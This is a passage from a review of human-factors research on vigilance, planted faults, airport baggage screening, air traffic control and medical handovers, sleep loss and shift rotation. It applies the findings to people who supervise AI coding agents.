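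Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Longer inspection may help, but finding and repairing a defect also takes time, so the difference does not show that making people wait would improve their work. Beginning programmers resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

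Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A failure may therefore make people more alert, and a single task with correct code may be enough to undo that effect.

This evidence is thin, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people, and the two groups often had different tasks, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task, but groups this small limit how well such an adjustment can work. Alone, 1 in 11 is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 41%. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups add up to 13 successes in 35 tasks, while the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 40% for silent defects that followed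 a visible failure, which would be 14. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those that came before one (39%). But "before" refers only to the order within a round. By the second round, everyone had already seen a visible failure and their own earlier results, so this comparison cannot show how people behave before they have any reason to be suspicious.

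Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They targeted their checks better but did not check more often. Feedback may have helped, as it did in Mackworth's experiments. Participants may also have become used to the tasks, or realised that the researchers were planting defects. One said that the first results had made them suspect a trap. A comparison group without feedback would have helped to separate these explanations.

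Dissanayake and colleagues cite research by Kaufman and colleagues (2026), in which programmers had difficulty telling correct AI-generated work from incorrect but remained confident in their judgements. They also cite evidence from Fan and colleagues (2026) that repeatedly checking the output of coding assistants adds to mental load and fatigue. An experiment that followed the same programmers through a full day of reviews could show whether fatigue makes them miss more silent defects.

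### Countermeasures tested in the laboratory

One way to counter the prevalence effect is to plant extra faults. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that making targets rare changed people's criterion but not their sensitivity. Several attempts to shift the criterion back failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback on each answer worked. People then kept a better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

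That is encouraging for anyone who wants to plant faults in a supervisor's queue, but it suggests that the feedback matters too. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, likewise cite studies in which feedback improved monitoring and the improvement lasted after the feedback ended. They found contradictory results for many other ways of improving vigilance, and suggest that differences between the experiments may be one reason.

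If alertness really fades after a single correct task, as the coding experiment suggests, an occasional planted fault will do little for the tasks that follow. Reviewing code also differs from searching for tools in pictures. The volunteers in Wolfe's experiments already knew what they were looking for, so a looser criterion was enough to help them, but a programmer who does not think to test a refund needs a better idea of what could go wrong.

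Varying the automation's reliability greatly improved monitoring in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, but deliberately making a good system less reliable can let more malfunctions through. Suppose an automatic system catches 99% of malfunctions and its supervisor catches 33% of the rest. About 0.67% of malfunctions get past both. If the system catches only 90% for half of the time, it misses 5.5% on average. Even if the supervisor now catches 82% of those, about 1% get past both, more than before. Simulated failures could keep the supervisor alert without this drawback, provided they never reach the real equipment or hide a real fault.

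Another approach is to give the work back to the person for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulation. At first, all groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures. Some people then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards they noticed more of its failures than people who had used the automation the whole time. The benefit was about the same whether everyone had a turn at manual control or only those who had been monitoring badly.

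A more ambitious version measures the supervisor's attention and adjusts the automation to match. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested this with 14 professional air traffic controllers and simulated traffic based on Munich Airport. Each controller completed two 45-minute scenarios. In one, the automation handled almost everything. In the other, a program calculated a vigilance score from brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Every five minutes, the program gave the controller some of the work if the score had been mostly low, or returned that work to the automation if the score had been high.

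On a scale from 0 to 1, the average vigilance score was 0.42 with fixed automation and 0.51 with adaptive automation. The share of time that the program classed as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. But the program used the same score to decide when to change the automation, so a higher score is not enough by itself to show that controllers would catch more conflicts between aircraft. The score may have risen simply because controllers with more to do produce different brain activity.

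How the program learned to calculate the score adds to this doubt. Each controller first monitored traffic for 15 minutes. The program treated the first five minutes, during which the experimenters asked two questions about the traffic, as an example of high vigilance, and the last five as an example of low vigilance. It may therefore have learned partly to distinguish answering questions from watching a screen. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that eye movements, performance and the controllers' own ratings also supported the adaptive system. However, the low-automation mode changed many things at once. It gave controllers manual tasks, highlighted aircraft they had not looked at, enlarged their sector and asked them questions. An experiment could test whether the electrodes are necessary by giving other controllers the same changes on a fixed timetable and checking whether they do equally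 well.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) reports that brain recordings can distinguish higher from lower vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. However, part of the evidence appears to come from the same controllers, so it is not an independent test of the adaptive system. Other sensors did less well. In the autopilot experiment, a program that used eye movements to predict whether a person was about to respond slowly or quickly was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the coding experiment, neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably predicted that someone was about to miss a defect.

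Aich and colleagues combined five measurements from wearable devices, including heart rate and breathing rate, into one index. The index changed between the start and end of simulator sessions for 13 trainee controllers, but the change was not statistically significant in 38 controllers working real shifts. A standard reaction-time test of vigilance showed no significant change in the trainees, so it is hard to know whether the index changed because they had become less vigilant or because of some other effect of the session. Such an index needs to predict missed faults before an employer relies on it.

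### From volunteers to people on duty

These experiments can show that waiting, rare faults or reliable automation affects monitoring, because researchers can change one of these factors while holding much else constant. They are less useful for predicting how many faults a person will miss at work.

Volunteers in these experiments expect something to happen. Mackworth's observers were shown 48 signals in two hours, and the coding agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks. The reviewer in the earlier calculation, by contrast, encountered a real fault about once in 20 working days. Reproducing that rate with 36 people, each waiting for one fault, would take 720 working days of their time. It would yield only 36 observations, enough to estimate a hit rate of 40% to within about 16 percentage points. Researchers therefore make faults more common, even though the frequency of faults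 affects how people search.

The consequences also differ, which could make people look either worse or better in the laboratory than they are at work. One programmer in the coding experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve much effort. Someone responsible for an aircraft or a hospital patient might check more carefully. But a volunteer loses nothing by raising a false alarm, while an employee who repeatedly stops a production line may be criticized by a manager.

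Volunteers in an experiment that lasts an hour or two also have too little time to develop an experienced operator's knowledge or habits. Such an operator may know which instrument tends to stick or which part of a program usually causes trouble, and so may catch faults that a newcomer would miss. But the operator has also had months to get used to the automation being nearly always right.

Short experiments also leave out many of the conditions of a working shift. Volunteers usually arrive rested and work alone, with no handover from a tired colleague. Even the professional controllers in Di Flumeri's study worked in 45-minute scenarios. To measure how watch length and rotation affect people who do the work every day, researchers need records from real workplaces, such as airport security checkpoints.

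## Field data on breaks, rotation and handovers

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide which ones a colleague should open. Real bombs and guns are too rare in hand luggage for an airport to measure from them how well its screeners search. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message on the screen says that the threat was fake or that the screener missed it. The software also records each result, which gives the airport a hit rate for each screener during ordinary work.

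*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) puts the share of bags with a planted threat at about 1% to 4%. Airports hope these extra targets will also counter the prevalence effect. *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* (Carnegie Mellon University) offers some support for this. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, but about 25% when threats were more frequent.

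In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from the airport where they worked, and about 34% looked unrealistic. Some threats lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, were in places where no attacker would hide a weapon. The problem affected 65% of the threats that the software had added to trays of loose items, but only 8% of those added to bags.

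Screeners probably find unrealistic images easier to spot than real threats, so the 88% hit rate at that airport is likely too high. Such images may also hide part of the effect of tiredness. If a tired screener still notices a gun on top of a purse, only the more realistic images can reveal a decline.

Individual scores are also imprecise. Buser found that a screener must see about 100 planted images before the score is reliable enough to use. Even then, a hit rate of 86% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If 2% of bags contain a planted image, a screener has to check about 5,000 bags to see 100.

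Despite these flaws, the scores are useful for comparisons. Screeners with higher scores also do better in certification tests. Buser compared the scores with covert tests, in which people try to carry real threats through a checkpoint, and concluded that planted images can be a valid measure. The software usually cannot count false alarms, which is a more serious problem for research. It records that a screener rejected a bag, but not whether the bag was harmless, so researchers cannot fully separate a fall in sensitivity from a stricter criterion.

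### The 20-minute limit

European rules allow a screener to inspect X-ray images for at most 20 minutes at a time. The screener must then take a 10-minute break or move to another task, such as searching bags by hand. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, believe the limit comes from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's, but their only evidence is a conversation with an airport security expert. The usual period in the United States was 30 minutes, according to Speed, Silva and colleagues in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (2015).

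Speed and colleagues point out that searching bags differs from a typical vigilance experiment. In those experiments, a signal usually disappears within a second or two, so an observer whose attention lapses briefly may miss it entirely. A bag stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision, so a brief lapse may only delay the decision. Speed and colleagues had 187 American screeners inspect images for two hours without a break. Their slides don't report the effect on accuracy, but they show that pace varied widely, from 85 bags for the slowest screener to 1,000 for the fastest.

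Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave screeners an hour-long simulated screening task. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group, but the group with breaks reported less distress. Screeners got steadily faster, and after the first 20 minutes they raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had begun to require more evidence before flagging a bag.

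Results may differ in longer sessions. In a laboratory experiment by Ghylin and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues describe, professional screeners worked for four hours. Their hits and false alarms were both lower after the first hour.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed screeners' responses to planted images at a working airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. When screeners inspected few images a minute, their miss rate stayed the same throughout. When they inspected more than 5.4 a minute, it rose from 6% to 8% after 20 minutes and to 13% after 30. Most of the increase came after the 20-minute European limit, which is a reason to keep the limit during busy periods but not necessarily at other times.

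### Four months at one airport

Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions on the job. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups, then analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 screened for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 for about 20 minutes. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and they inspected 436,512 images over four months.

The average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% for long sessions and 85.7% for short ones. But hit rates varied so much from person to person that a true difference of four percentage points could have gone undetected in groups of this size.

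Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the load was high. The estimates imply a drop from about 87% to 81% between fairly early and fairly late in a busy session (one standard deviation either side of the average time). Only 15% of images came at such a high load. At an average load, the fall was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a small loss of nearly two percentage points for each standard deviation of time.

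As sessions went on, screeners also made decisions faster and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand. The decline in hits was worst when there was a lot to do, whereas boredom should have made it worst when there was little. Screeners should not have become faster if they had simply run out of mental capacity. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's version of the effort-saving theories described earlier, in which people protect their reserves by searching more quickly and so find less.

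In this experiment, people in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and they recorded doing so in 129 of their 1,170 sessions. Other sessions ended early for outside reasons. The average session lasted only 35 minutes, so data for the last part of the hour come from fewer people, probably those who felt most able to continue.

Letting screeners stop when they tire can hide a decline in detection. Suppose that after 30 minutes half of the screeners tire and start to miss 24% of threats, while the other half continue to miss 14%. The recorded miss rate stays at 14% if the tired half stop, but rises to 19% if everyone has to continue. The results therefore apply better to an airport that lets people stop than to one that makes them work for an hour.

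Fifteen members of the long-session group also answered a survey. On average, they said screening became difficult after 39 minutes and the best session length was about 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if studies elsewhere, including at noisy checkpoints, give similar results.

### Quiet rooms and busy checkpoints

A much larger set of records shows a decline even in sessions of the usual length. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 planted images that 1,482 screeners saw over two years at one European airport. The same screeners worked at the checkpoint on some days and in a quiet room on others.

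In both places, the hit rate fell with time on task, and it fell faster when the load was high. At an average load, it fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time, in sessions of no more than 25 minutes. The long-session group in the four-month study saw only about 6,300 planted images, too few to detect such a small change. The two results are therefore compatible, and "no decline at ordinary loads" probably means a decline too small for that study to measure.

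Where screeners worked made more difference than how long they had been working. They missed 13.1% of planted threats at the checkpoint and 1.1 percentage points fewer in the quiet room, a reduction of about 9%. Noise averaged 32 decibels in the quiet room and 65 at the checkpoint, and the quiet room had no impatient passengers. Latscha and colleagues could not determine which of these differences, if either, explained the improvement.

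The study also could not establish whether screeners in the quiet room had become better at recognising threats or more willing to flag bags. They spotted threats faster there, and when they missed one they had looked at the bag for longer. Greater willingness to flag bags would produce the same pattern, and would also send more harmless bags to be searched. The decline over time was about the same in both places, so noise and passengers are unlikely to be its main cause.

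In the four-month study, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, load, date and hour of the day combined. An airport may therefore gain more from choosing and training its screeners well than from changing the length of a session.

### Why the decline is smaller than in Mackworth's experiment

Mackworth's observers missed ten percentage points more signals in their second half hour than in their first. Screeners' detection rate at an ordinary load seems to fall by less than one percentage point over a session of about 20 minutes. The task probably explains part of the difference, because screeners can look at a bag until they decide, while Mackworth's observers had to notice a pointer's jump as it happened. The hour-long simulation supports this explanation, because it found no decline even though it took place outside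 a working airport.

Selection may also matter. Airports test their screeners, and European rules require those who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to the screen. People who find the work unbearable can leave. The researchers then exclude anyone with too few sessions or too few planted images. But the performance of experienced professionals can still decline, as Ghylin's four-hour experiment showed.

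Threat image projection may prevent some of the decline that researchers use it to measure, because it gives screeners feedback, and feedback helped Mackworth's observers. In the four-month study, about 2% of images contained a planted threat and screeners in the long-session group inspected about seven images a minute, so they met a planted threat roughly every six or seven minutes and learned immediately whether they had found it. A monitor who receives no planted faults could therefore tire faster than these screeners did. Researchers could test the effect of feedback by delaying it until the end of the session for some screeners.

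Freedom to stop may have reduced any decline in performance in the four-month study. It does not explain why the decline was small in the records that Latscha and colleagues analysed, because those sessions normally ended after about 20 minutes.

If fatigue does as little harm as these records suggest, the earlier formula for watch length gives long watches, and the best length depends mainly on how much is lost at each change of monitor.

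### Errors soon after a controller takes over

The best-known evidence that changing the person who monitors a system is dangerous comes from air traffic control. The American authorities record an operational error when a controller's action or inaction brings aircraft closer together than the rules allow. They also record how long the controller had been "on position", or in charge of that airspace. *The Role of Shift Work and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors and Incidents* (Della Rocco, 1999) covers 3,222 records of errors and related incidents from 1988 to 1994. Nearly half of the errors happened in the first 30 minutes on position, usually after the controller returned from a break.

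Other researchers repeatedly found the same pattern. In *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006) examined 154 documents spanning 45 years and found that, in all types of control facility, a relatively high share of errors came in the first 20 minutes after a controller took over a position. Managers often blamed the handover briefing between controllers and tried to improve it, but the early errors continued.

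These figures do not show that the first half hour is riskier, because everyone who takes a position works the first minute but many leave before the sixtieth. Suppose 100 controllers start work and half of them leave after 30 minutes. If the risk of an error is the same in every minute, two-thirds of the errors in that hour will happen in the first half. To compare the risks, researchers must divide the errors at each stage by the number of controllers still working. Della Rocco recognised the need for such a correction, but for years labour agreements prevented researchers from obtaining records of shifts without errors.

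Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, finally had enough of these records to do it. They covered 1,397,206 turns on position in 2006 at six American centres that control aircraft between airports. There were 290 errors, and exactly half happened in the first 30 minutes of a turn, much as in the older data. Bailey counted how many controllers were still on position at the start of each ten-minute period. The table combines those periods into half hours and leaves out two errors made after two hours.

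| Minutes on position | Errors | Ten-minute periods started | Errors per 100,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 145 | 3,819,000 | 3.8 |
| 30–60 | 85 | 2,591,000 | 3.3 |
| 60–90 | 47 | 1,141,000 | 4.1 |
| 90–120 | 11 | 327,000 | 3.4 |

The first half hour contained 50% of these errors and 48% of the periods worked. The apparent danger of the early minutes almost disappears.

Bailey still suspected a small effect of handovers, because the risk was higher in the first ten minutes than in the second ten. He rounded the two rates to four and three errors per 100,000, which would attribute 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes to the change of position. The unrounded rates are 3.7 and 3.4, which would attribute only four or five errors to it. He could not explain a larger increase between the second and third periods.

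He also noticed a higher rate between 60 and 80 minutes and wondered whether it was a sign of fatigue. At the average rate in the table, there would have been about 32 errors in those 20 minutes. There were 41, and chance could well explain the difference. The hint of fatigue is slightly stronger if controllers who left during a ten-minute period are counted as having worked half of it, which gives a rate of 4.9 for 60 to 90 minutes and 4.0 for the first half hour.

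Handovers and fatigue could both matter even if the rate is nearly constant, because their effects may offset each other, as in the earlier model of a watch. Bailey also did not adjust for traffic. If supervisors relieve people sooner in busy airspace, those who stay longest will have had the easiest work, which would hide an effect of fatigue.

### What the incoming controller has to learn

A briefing is only one part of a handover. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) describes how an incoming air traffic controller ideally takes over. The controller recalls how that piece of airspace normally works, reads the latest notices, and then watches the radar and the colleague at work. The outgoing controller gives a recorded briefing from a checklist, covering items such as aircraft in holding patterns and agreements with other controllers.

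The incoming controller has to infer the outgoing controller's plan from all this. An aircraft may look safe on the radar but need to turn within ten minutes, and only someone who knows the plan will expect the turn. The incoming controller then predicts how the traffic will move, looks for conflicts not mentioned in the briefing, and either adopts the old plan or makes a new one. After the transfer, the outgoing controller stays to watch, usually for less than 30 seconds.

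An experienced controller can skip most of this and rely on a general feel for the airspace. The briefing will sound complete on the recording either way, since the recording does not show whether the listener understood it.

This makes it hard to find out how many errors handovers cause. Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 errors from 2001 to 2004. Investigators had ticked a box naming the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them, or 23%. Only 21% of these 455 errors happened in the first ten minutes on position, and their spread over time on position was much like that of errors in general. Only 74 of the 455 written accounts mentioned the briefing, so the ticked box is weak evidence that the briefing contributed to the error.

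Investigators or experts identified a specific problem with the briefing in only 37 errors, just over half of which came in the first ten minutes. In that period, the newcomer had not used information from the briefing in nine cases, and the briefing was incomplete in five. In the next ten minutes, the counts were two and four. These numbers are too small for firm conclusions, but they suggest that improving what the outgoing person says will solve only part of the problem.

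Bailey and colleagues also distinguished replacing a controller from sending someone to help an overloaded one. Most of the 74 errors whose written accounts mentioned a briefing involved a replacement, and those errors peaked in the first ten minutes. Errors after a call for help were most common 30 to 50 minutes into the turn. A helper can relieve an overloaded controller, but the two then have to divide the work correctly while traffic keeps moving.

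### Handovers in medicine

Anaesthetists sometimes take over from one another during an operation, and in this field researchers have been able to assign handovers at random. An earlier observational study, published by Jones and colleagues in 2018, covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada. In 5,941 cases, one anaesthetist handed over completely to another. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the rest.

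But long and difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift and so involve a handover. When Jones and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients and operations, the gap shrank from 15 to 6.8 percentage points. They could only adjust for differences that hospitals record, so harder cases could also explain part of the remaining gap.

The HandiCAP trial, which Meersch and colleagues published in 2022, avoided this problem. In 12 German hospitals, the researchers randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients to have either one anaesthetist throughout a major operation or a complete handover to another. Within 30 days, 30% of patients with a handover and 33% of those without one had died, been readmitted or had a serious complication. The results were compatible with anything from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes after a handover to 1.9 points more, which does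 not fit the increase Jones and colleagues had estimated.

The trial measured the combined effect of losing context and gaining a fresh anaesthetist. Half of the patients were under anaesthesia for about four and a half hours or more, so anaesthetists who stayed throughout often worked for a long time. Anaesthetists who know they are in a trial may take more care than they would late on a busy evening, so the result does not show that a careless handover is safe.

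I-PASS, a programme for doctors who hand over hospital patients at the end of a shift, shows that the quality of a handover can matter. The outgoing doctor describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. In 2014 Starmer and colleagues reported results from 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. After the programme began, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm fell by 30%. Handovers took about as long as before.

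The study compared periods before and after the change, without a control group of hospitals over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed. However, harm that staff could not have prevented hardly changed, which is some evidence against a general improvement in patients' health or care. The programme also included training and observation, and the study cannot separate their effects from that of the checklist. Having the person taking over repeat the main points does at least address a weakness in the controllers' handovers, where a complete briefing did not guarantee understanding.

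### What carries over to watching AI systems

None of these people were supervising AI agents, but some of the lessons concern measurement and do not depend on the kind of work. If a company finds that most of the faults its reviewers miss occur early in their shifts, it should count how many reviewers were on duty at each stage, as Bailey did, before it blames handovers.

Planted faults can also measure hit rates for people who check an agent's work, but only if the faults resemble real ones. Even airport software that uses X-ray pictures of threats often puts them in implausible places. An engineer who invents errors for an agent's code could easily place them just as implausibly, and reviewers would then learn to recognise the engineer's style. A planted fault can also distract reviewers from a real one, so staff in the four-month airport study rescreened every bag whose X-ray image had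 contained a planted threat.

The airport data support Reid and colleagues' recommendation of a maximum load for each reviewer. Screeners under pressure searched faster and found less, and this got worse as the session went on. Reviewers of AI agents plausibly do the same, but the numbers will not transfer. Screeners took less than four seconds per image on average, while the programmers in the coding experiment spent several minutes on each task. A limit of 5.4 images a minute has no obvious equivalent for code changes, and these studies cannot show whether a reviewer's performance starts to fall after 20 minutes or three hours.

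Letting reviewers stop when they feel tired is easy, and the screeners who were allowed to stop reported more engagement with their work. But it works only if people notice their own decline, and in the coding experiment confidence was a poor guide to missed defects. The airport study did not test whether screeners stopped at the right moment, because none of them had to continue after they wanted to stop.

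Handing over a running agent is more like handing over a piece of airspace than like a screener moving to the next bag, because the incoming supervisor needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already changed, and which of its next actions can't be reversed. A checklist and a spoken summary by the newcomer would be sensible precautions, but their value for this work is untested. Nor has anyone measured how long a newcomer needs to understand an agent that has been running for days. A company could measure both by assigning handovers at random, as in the HandiCAP trial, and planting the same faults for supervisors who stay and those who take over.

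## Fatigue and skill over deployments of weeks, months and years

A break during a shift does not make up for lost sleep, which carries over from one shift to the next. Over months or years, people may also lose skills they no longer use, and the colleagues who understood the system may leave.

### Two weeks of short nights

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe an experiment they published with colleagues in 2003. Healthy young adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. After three days with full nights in bed, 13 of them spent four hours a night in bed for 14 nights, 13 spent six hours, and eight spent eight hours. Every two hours during the day, they took a ten-minute reaction test, in which a response of half a second or longer counted as a lapse of attention.

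Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group. In the other two groups they increased day after day and were still increasing at the end of the fortnight. By then, people with six hours in bed lapsed about as often as people who had gone one night without sleep, and people with four hours lapsed about as often as people who had gone two.

The participants hardly noticed the effects of losing sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then changed little, and the four-hour group did not feel significantly sleepier than the six-hour group. A rule that lets supervisors stop when they feel tired may therefore fail when they have been short of sleep for weeks.

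Lapses increased almost in proportion to the total hours people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 a day. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18, which exceeds that threshold by 2.2 hours a day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. The two-week excess is about 58 hours with four hours in bed and about two with eight. The researchers estimated the threshold from the same data, so the close fit is not an independent test. The threshold is also an average and may not apply to a particular person.

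On an arithmetic test, the eight-hour group improved steadily with practice, while the four-hour group barely improved. Nobody's score fell, so without the eight-hour group for comparison, an employer could have concluded that the short nights were harmless. Lost sleep could likewise hold back new supervisors who are still learning a system, without any visible decline in their performance.

In another experiment, Belenky and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. Performance got steadily worse only in the three-hour group. People with five or seven hours slowed down at first and then levelled off. The two experiments' results therefore conflict on whether moderately short nights keep making people worse or leave them at a lower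 but stable level, though one week may have been too short to tell.

Recovery was slow in these studies. Belenky's five- and seven-hour groups had not returned to normal after three nights with eight hours in bed, and in the longer experiment two such nights brought only partial recovery. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment by Banks and colleagues in which people spent five nights with four hours in bed, then had one recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and the faster they did mental work, but their attention did not improve in the same way. A weekend may therefore not be enough to restore attention, the ability a monitor needs most.

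Naps temporarily reduce the effects of sleep loss. In an 88-hour study by Van Dongen and Dinges, people who could nap for two hours in every 12 had far fewer lapses than those kept awake throughout. But they performed badly just after waking, especially at night and when they had already lost a lot of sleep. An on-call engineer woken by an alarm at 4 a.m. has to understand an unfamiliar fault during this period.

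All of these volunteers slept at night and had no job to do. Night workers sleep by day, when the body clock makes sleep shorter and lighter, so researchers have to study them separately.

### Four nights in a row

In 2003 Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker estimated how the risk of accidents and injuries changes over successive night shifts. They took studies that had recorded incidents over at least four nights in a row, set the risk on the first night at 1, and combined the figures for each later night. This method lets researchers pool data from dangerous and safe industries, but it assumes that people do similar work each night and that the same number of them are at work.

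*How to schedule night shift work* (Garde, Begtrup and colleagues, 2020) gives the results of a 2017 meta-analysis in which Fischer and colleagues updated these estimates with later studies.

| Successive night | Folkard and Tucker | Fischer and colleagues | Range compatible with Fischer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Second | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.92–1.21 |
| Third | 1.17 | 1.16 | 0.96–1.40 |
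| Fourth | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.14–1.62 |

Only the increase on the fourth night is statistically significant. If the central estimates are right, four nights in a row produce about 11% more injuries than two separate pairs of nights (4.57 units of risk compared with 4.10).

Hospital records from Denmark and Finland do not show the same pattern. Garde and colleagues also report Danish data in which employees who had worked four nights in a week had the same injury risk as those who had worked none. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* (Härmä and colleagues, 2020) compared the hours that more than 18,000 Finnish hospital employees worked before an injury with the hours the same people worked at another time, so differences between careful and careless people did not affect the comparison. Risk was higher in the shift after a night shift, but it did not rise with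 the number of nights worked in the preceding week. However, the hospital studies counted nights per week, whether or not they were consecutive.

The most direct evidence on people who monitor screens comes from *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, 2024). It analysed the work of 1,437 security screeners at a European airport, covering 82,251 planted threat images and almost four million ordinary bags. It compared night shifts starting between midnight and 3 a.m. with early shifts starting before 6 a.m. and standard morning shifts starting between 6 and 8 a.m.

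Screeners found 95% of the planted threats, and this rate did not differ significantly between kinds of shift. They wrongly rejected about 14% of bags. That rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard mornings and 0.45 points higher on early shifts, or between three and five extra searches per 1,000 bags. Sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) fell negligibly, from about 2.73 to 2.71.

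Tiredness did affect the screeners' speed. They took about eight seconds per image, and this varied by a few tenths of a second depending on how long they had probably been awake. They were slower early in the shift, faster a few hours later, and slower again after the middle of their day, much as expected from laboratory studies of the body clock.

The airport data and the accident estimates may both be right. National rules required a 48-hour break after three night shifts in a row, so these screeners never worked the fourth night, when the pooled injury risk is clearly higher. The airport study also compared night shifts with morning shifts, so it does not show whether a screener's third night was worse than the first.

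The work itself may explain more of the difference. A nurse who loses attention for half a second while holding a needle can be hurt, but a screener has up to 21 seconds to recheck the bag, so a brief lapse may only slow the decision. This fits what Riz à Porta and colleagues found. Screeners also changed tasks about every 20 minutes and got feedback on each planted threat. Someone who must notice a brief change on a quiet display has none of these protections, so the airport result may not apply to that job.

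The study could also have missed some harm because the airport took screeners' preferences into account, so people who cope badly with nights could often avoid them. The researchers did not have the shift timetable, so they inferred each shift from the first and last bag a person screened. But a laboratory experiment they cite gave a similar result with volunteers who were not screeners. During one simulated night, the volunteers missed no more threats than by day but raised 16% more false alarms, compared with 2% more at the airport. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that screeners adapted because they often worked several similar shifts in a row.

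### Fast, slow and fixed rotation

In a fast rotation, people work one to three nights before they change to other shifts or have days off. Their body clocks stay on daytime, so they are sleepy every night, but there is little time for lost sleep to accumulate. In a slow rotation, they work nights for a week or more. Their clocks begin to adjust, but they sleep about three hours less after each night shift and then must adjust back. People on fixed nights could in principle adapt completely, but most return to daytime life on their days off.

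According to *Self-Reported Sleepiness after 2, 4, and 7 Consecutive Night Shifts*, most studies find that people feel sleepiest on the first night, but the pooled injury risk is highest on the fourth. This may be because the body clock adjusts while lost sleep accumulates, and people notice the adjustment more easily than the lost sleep. The laboratory volunteers' ratings fit this explanation, since they stopped rising while lapses continued to increase.

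Garde and colleagues recommend at most three night shifts in a row, each no longer than nine hours, and at least 11 hours between shifts. They also report that people feel sleepier on slow rotations that run backwards (night, evening, day) than on fast ones that run forwards. The direction affects how long people have to rest between shifts. If the day shift runs from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. and the evening shift from 3 p.m. to 11 p.m., someone who moves from days to evenings on the next day has 24 hours off, while someone who moves from evenings to days has eight.

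Fixed nights also have some support. The systematic review *Shift and night work and long working hours* concludes that shift work that includes nights substantially raises the risk of accidents, but that working only nights may reduce this effect because the body clock adjusts. Garde and colleagues make a similar exception for oil rigs and other isolated workplaces, where sleeping by day is easier.

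A ship is isolated in the same way, but its crew may have to stand watch twice a day. On a common two-team system, officers work six hours and rest for six. They get 12 hours of rest a day, but each six-hour break has to include meals and washing, so nobody can sleep for much more than five hours at a time. With three teams, officers can work four hours and rest for eight. Project Horizon, a European study that put 90 officers through simulated voyages, found that those on the six-hour system were sleepier, although some officers on both systems fell asleep on watch.

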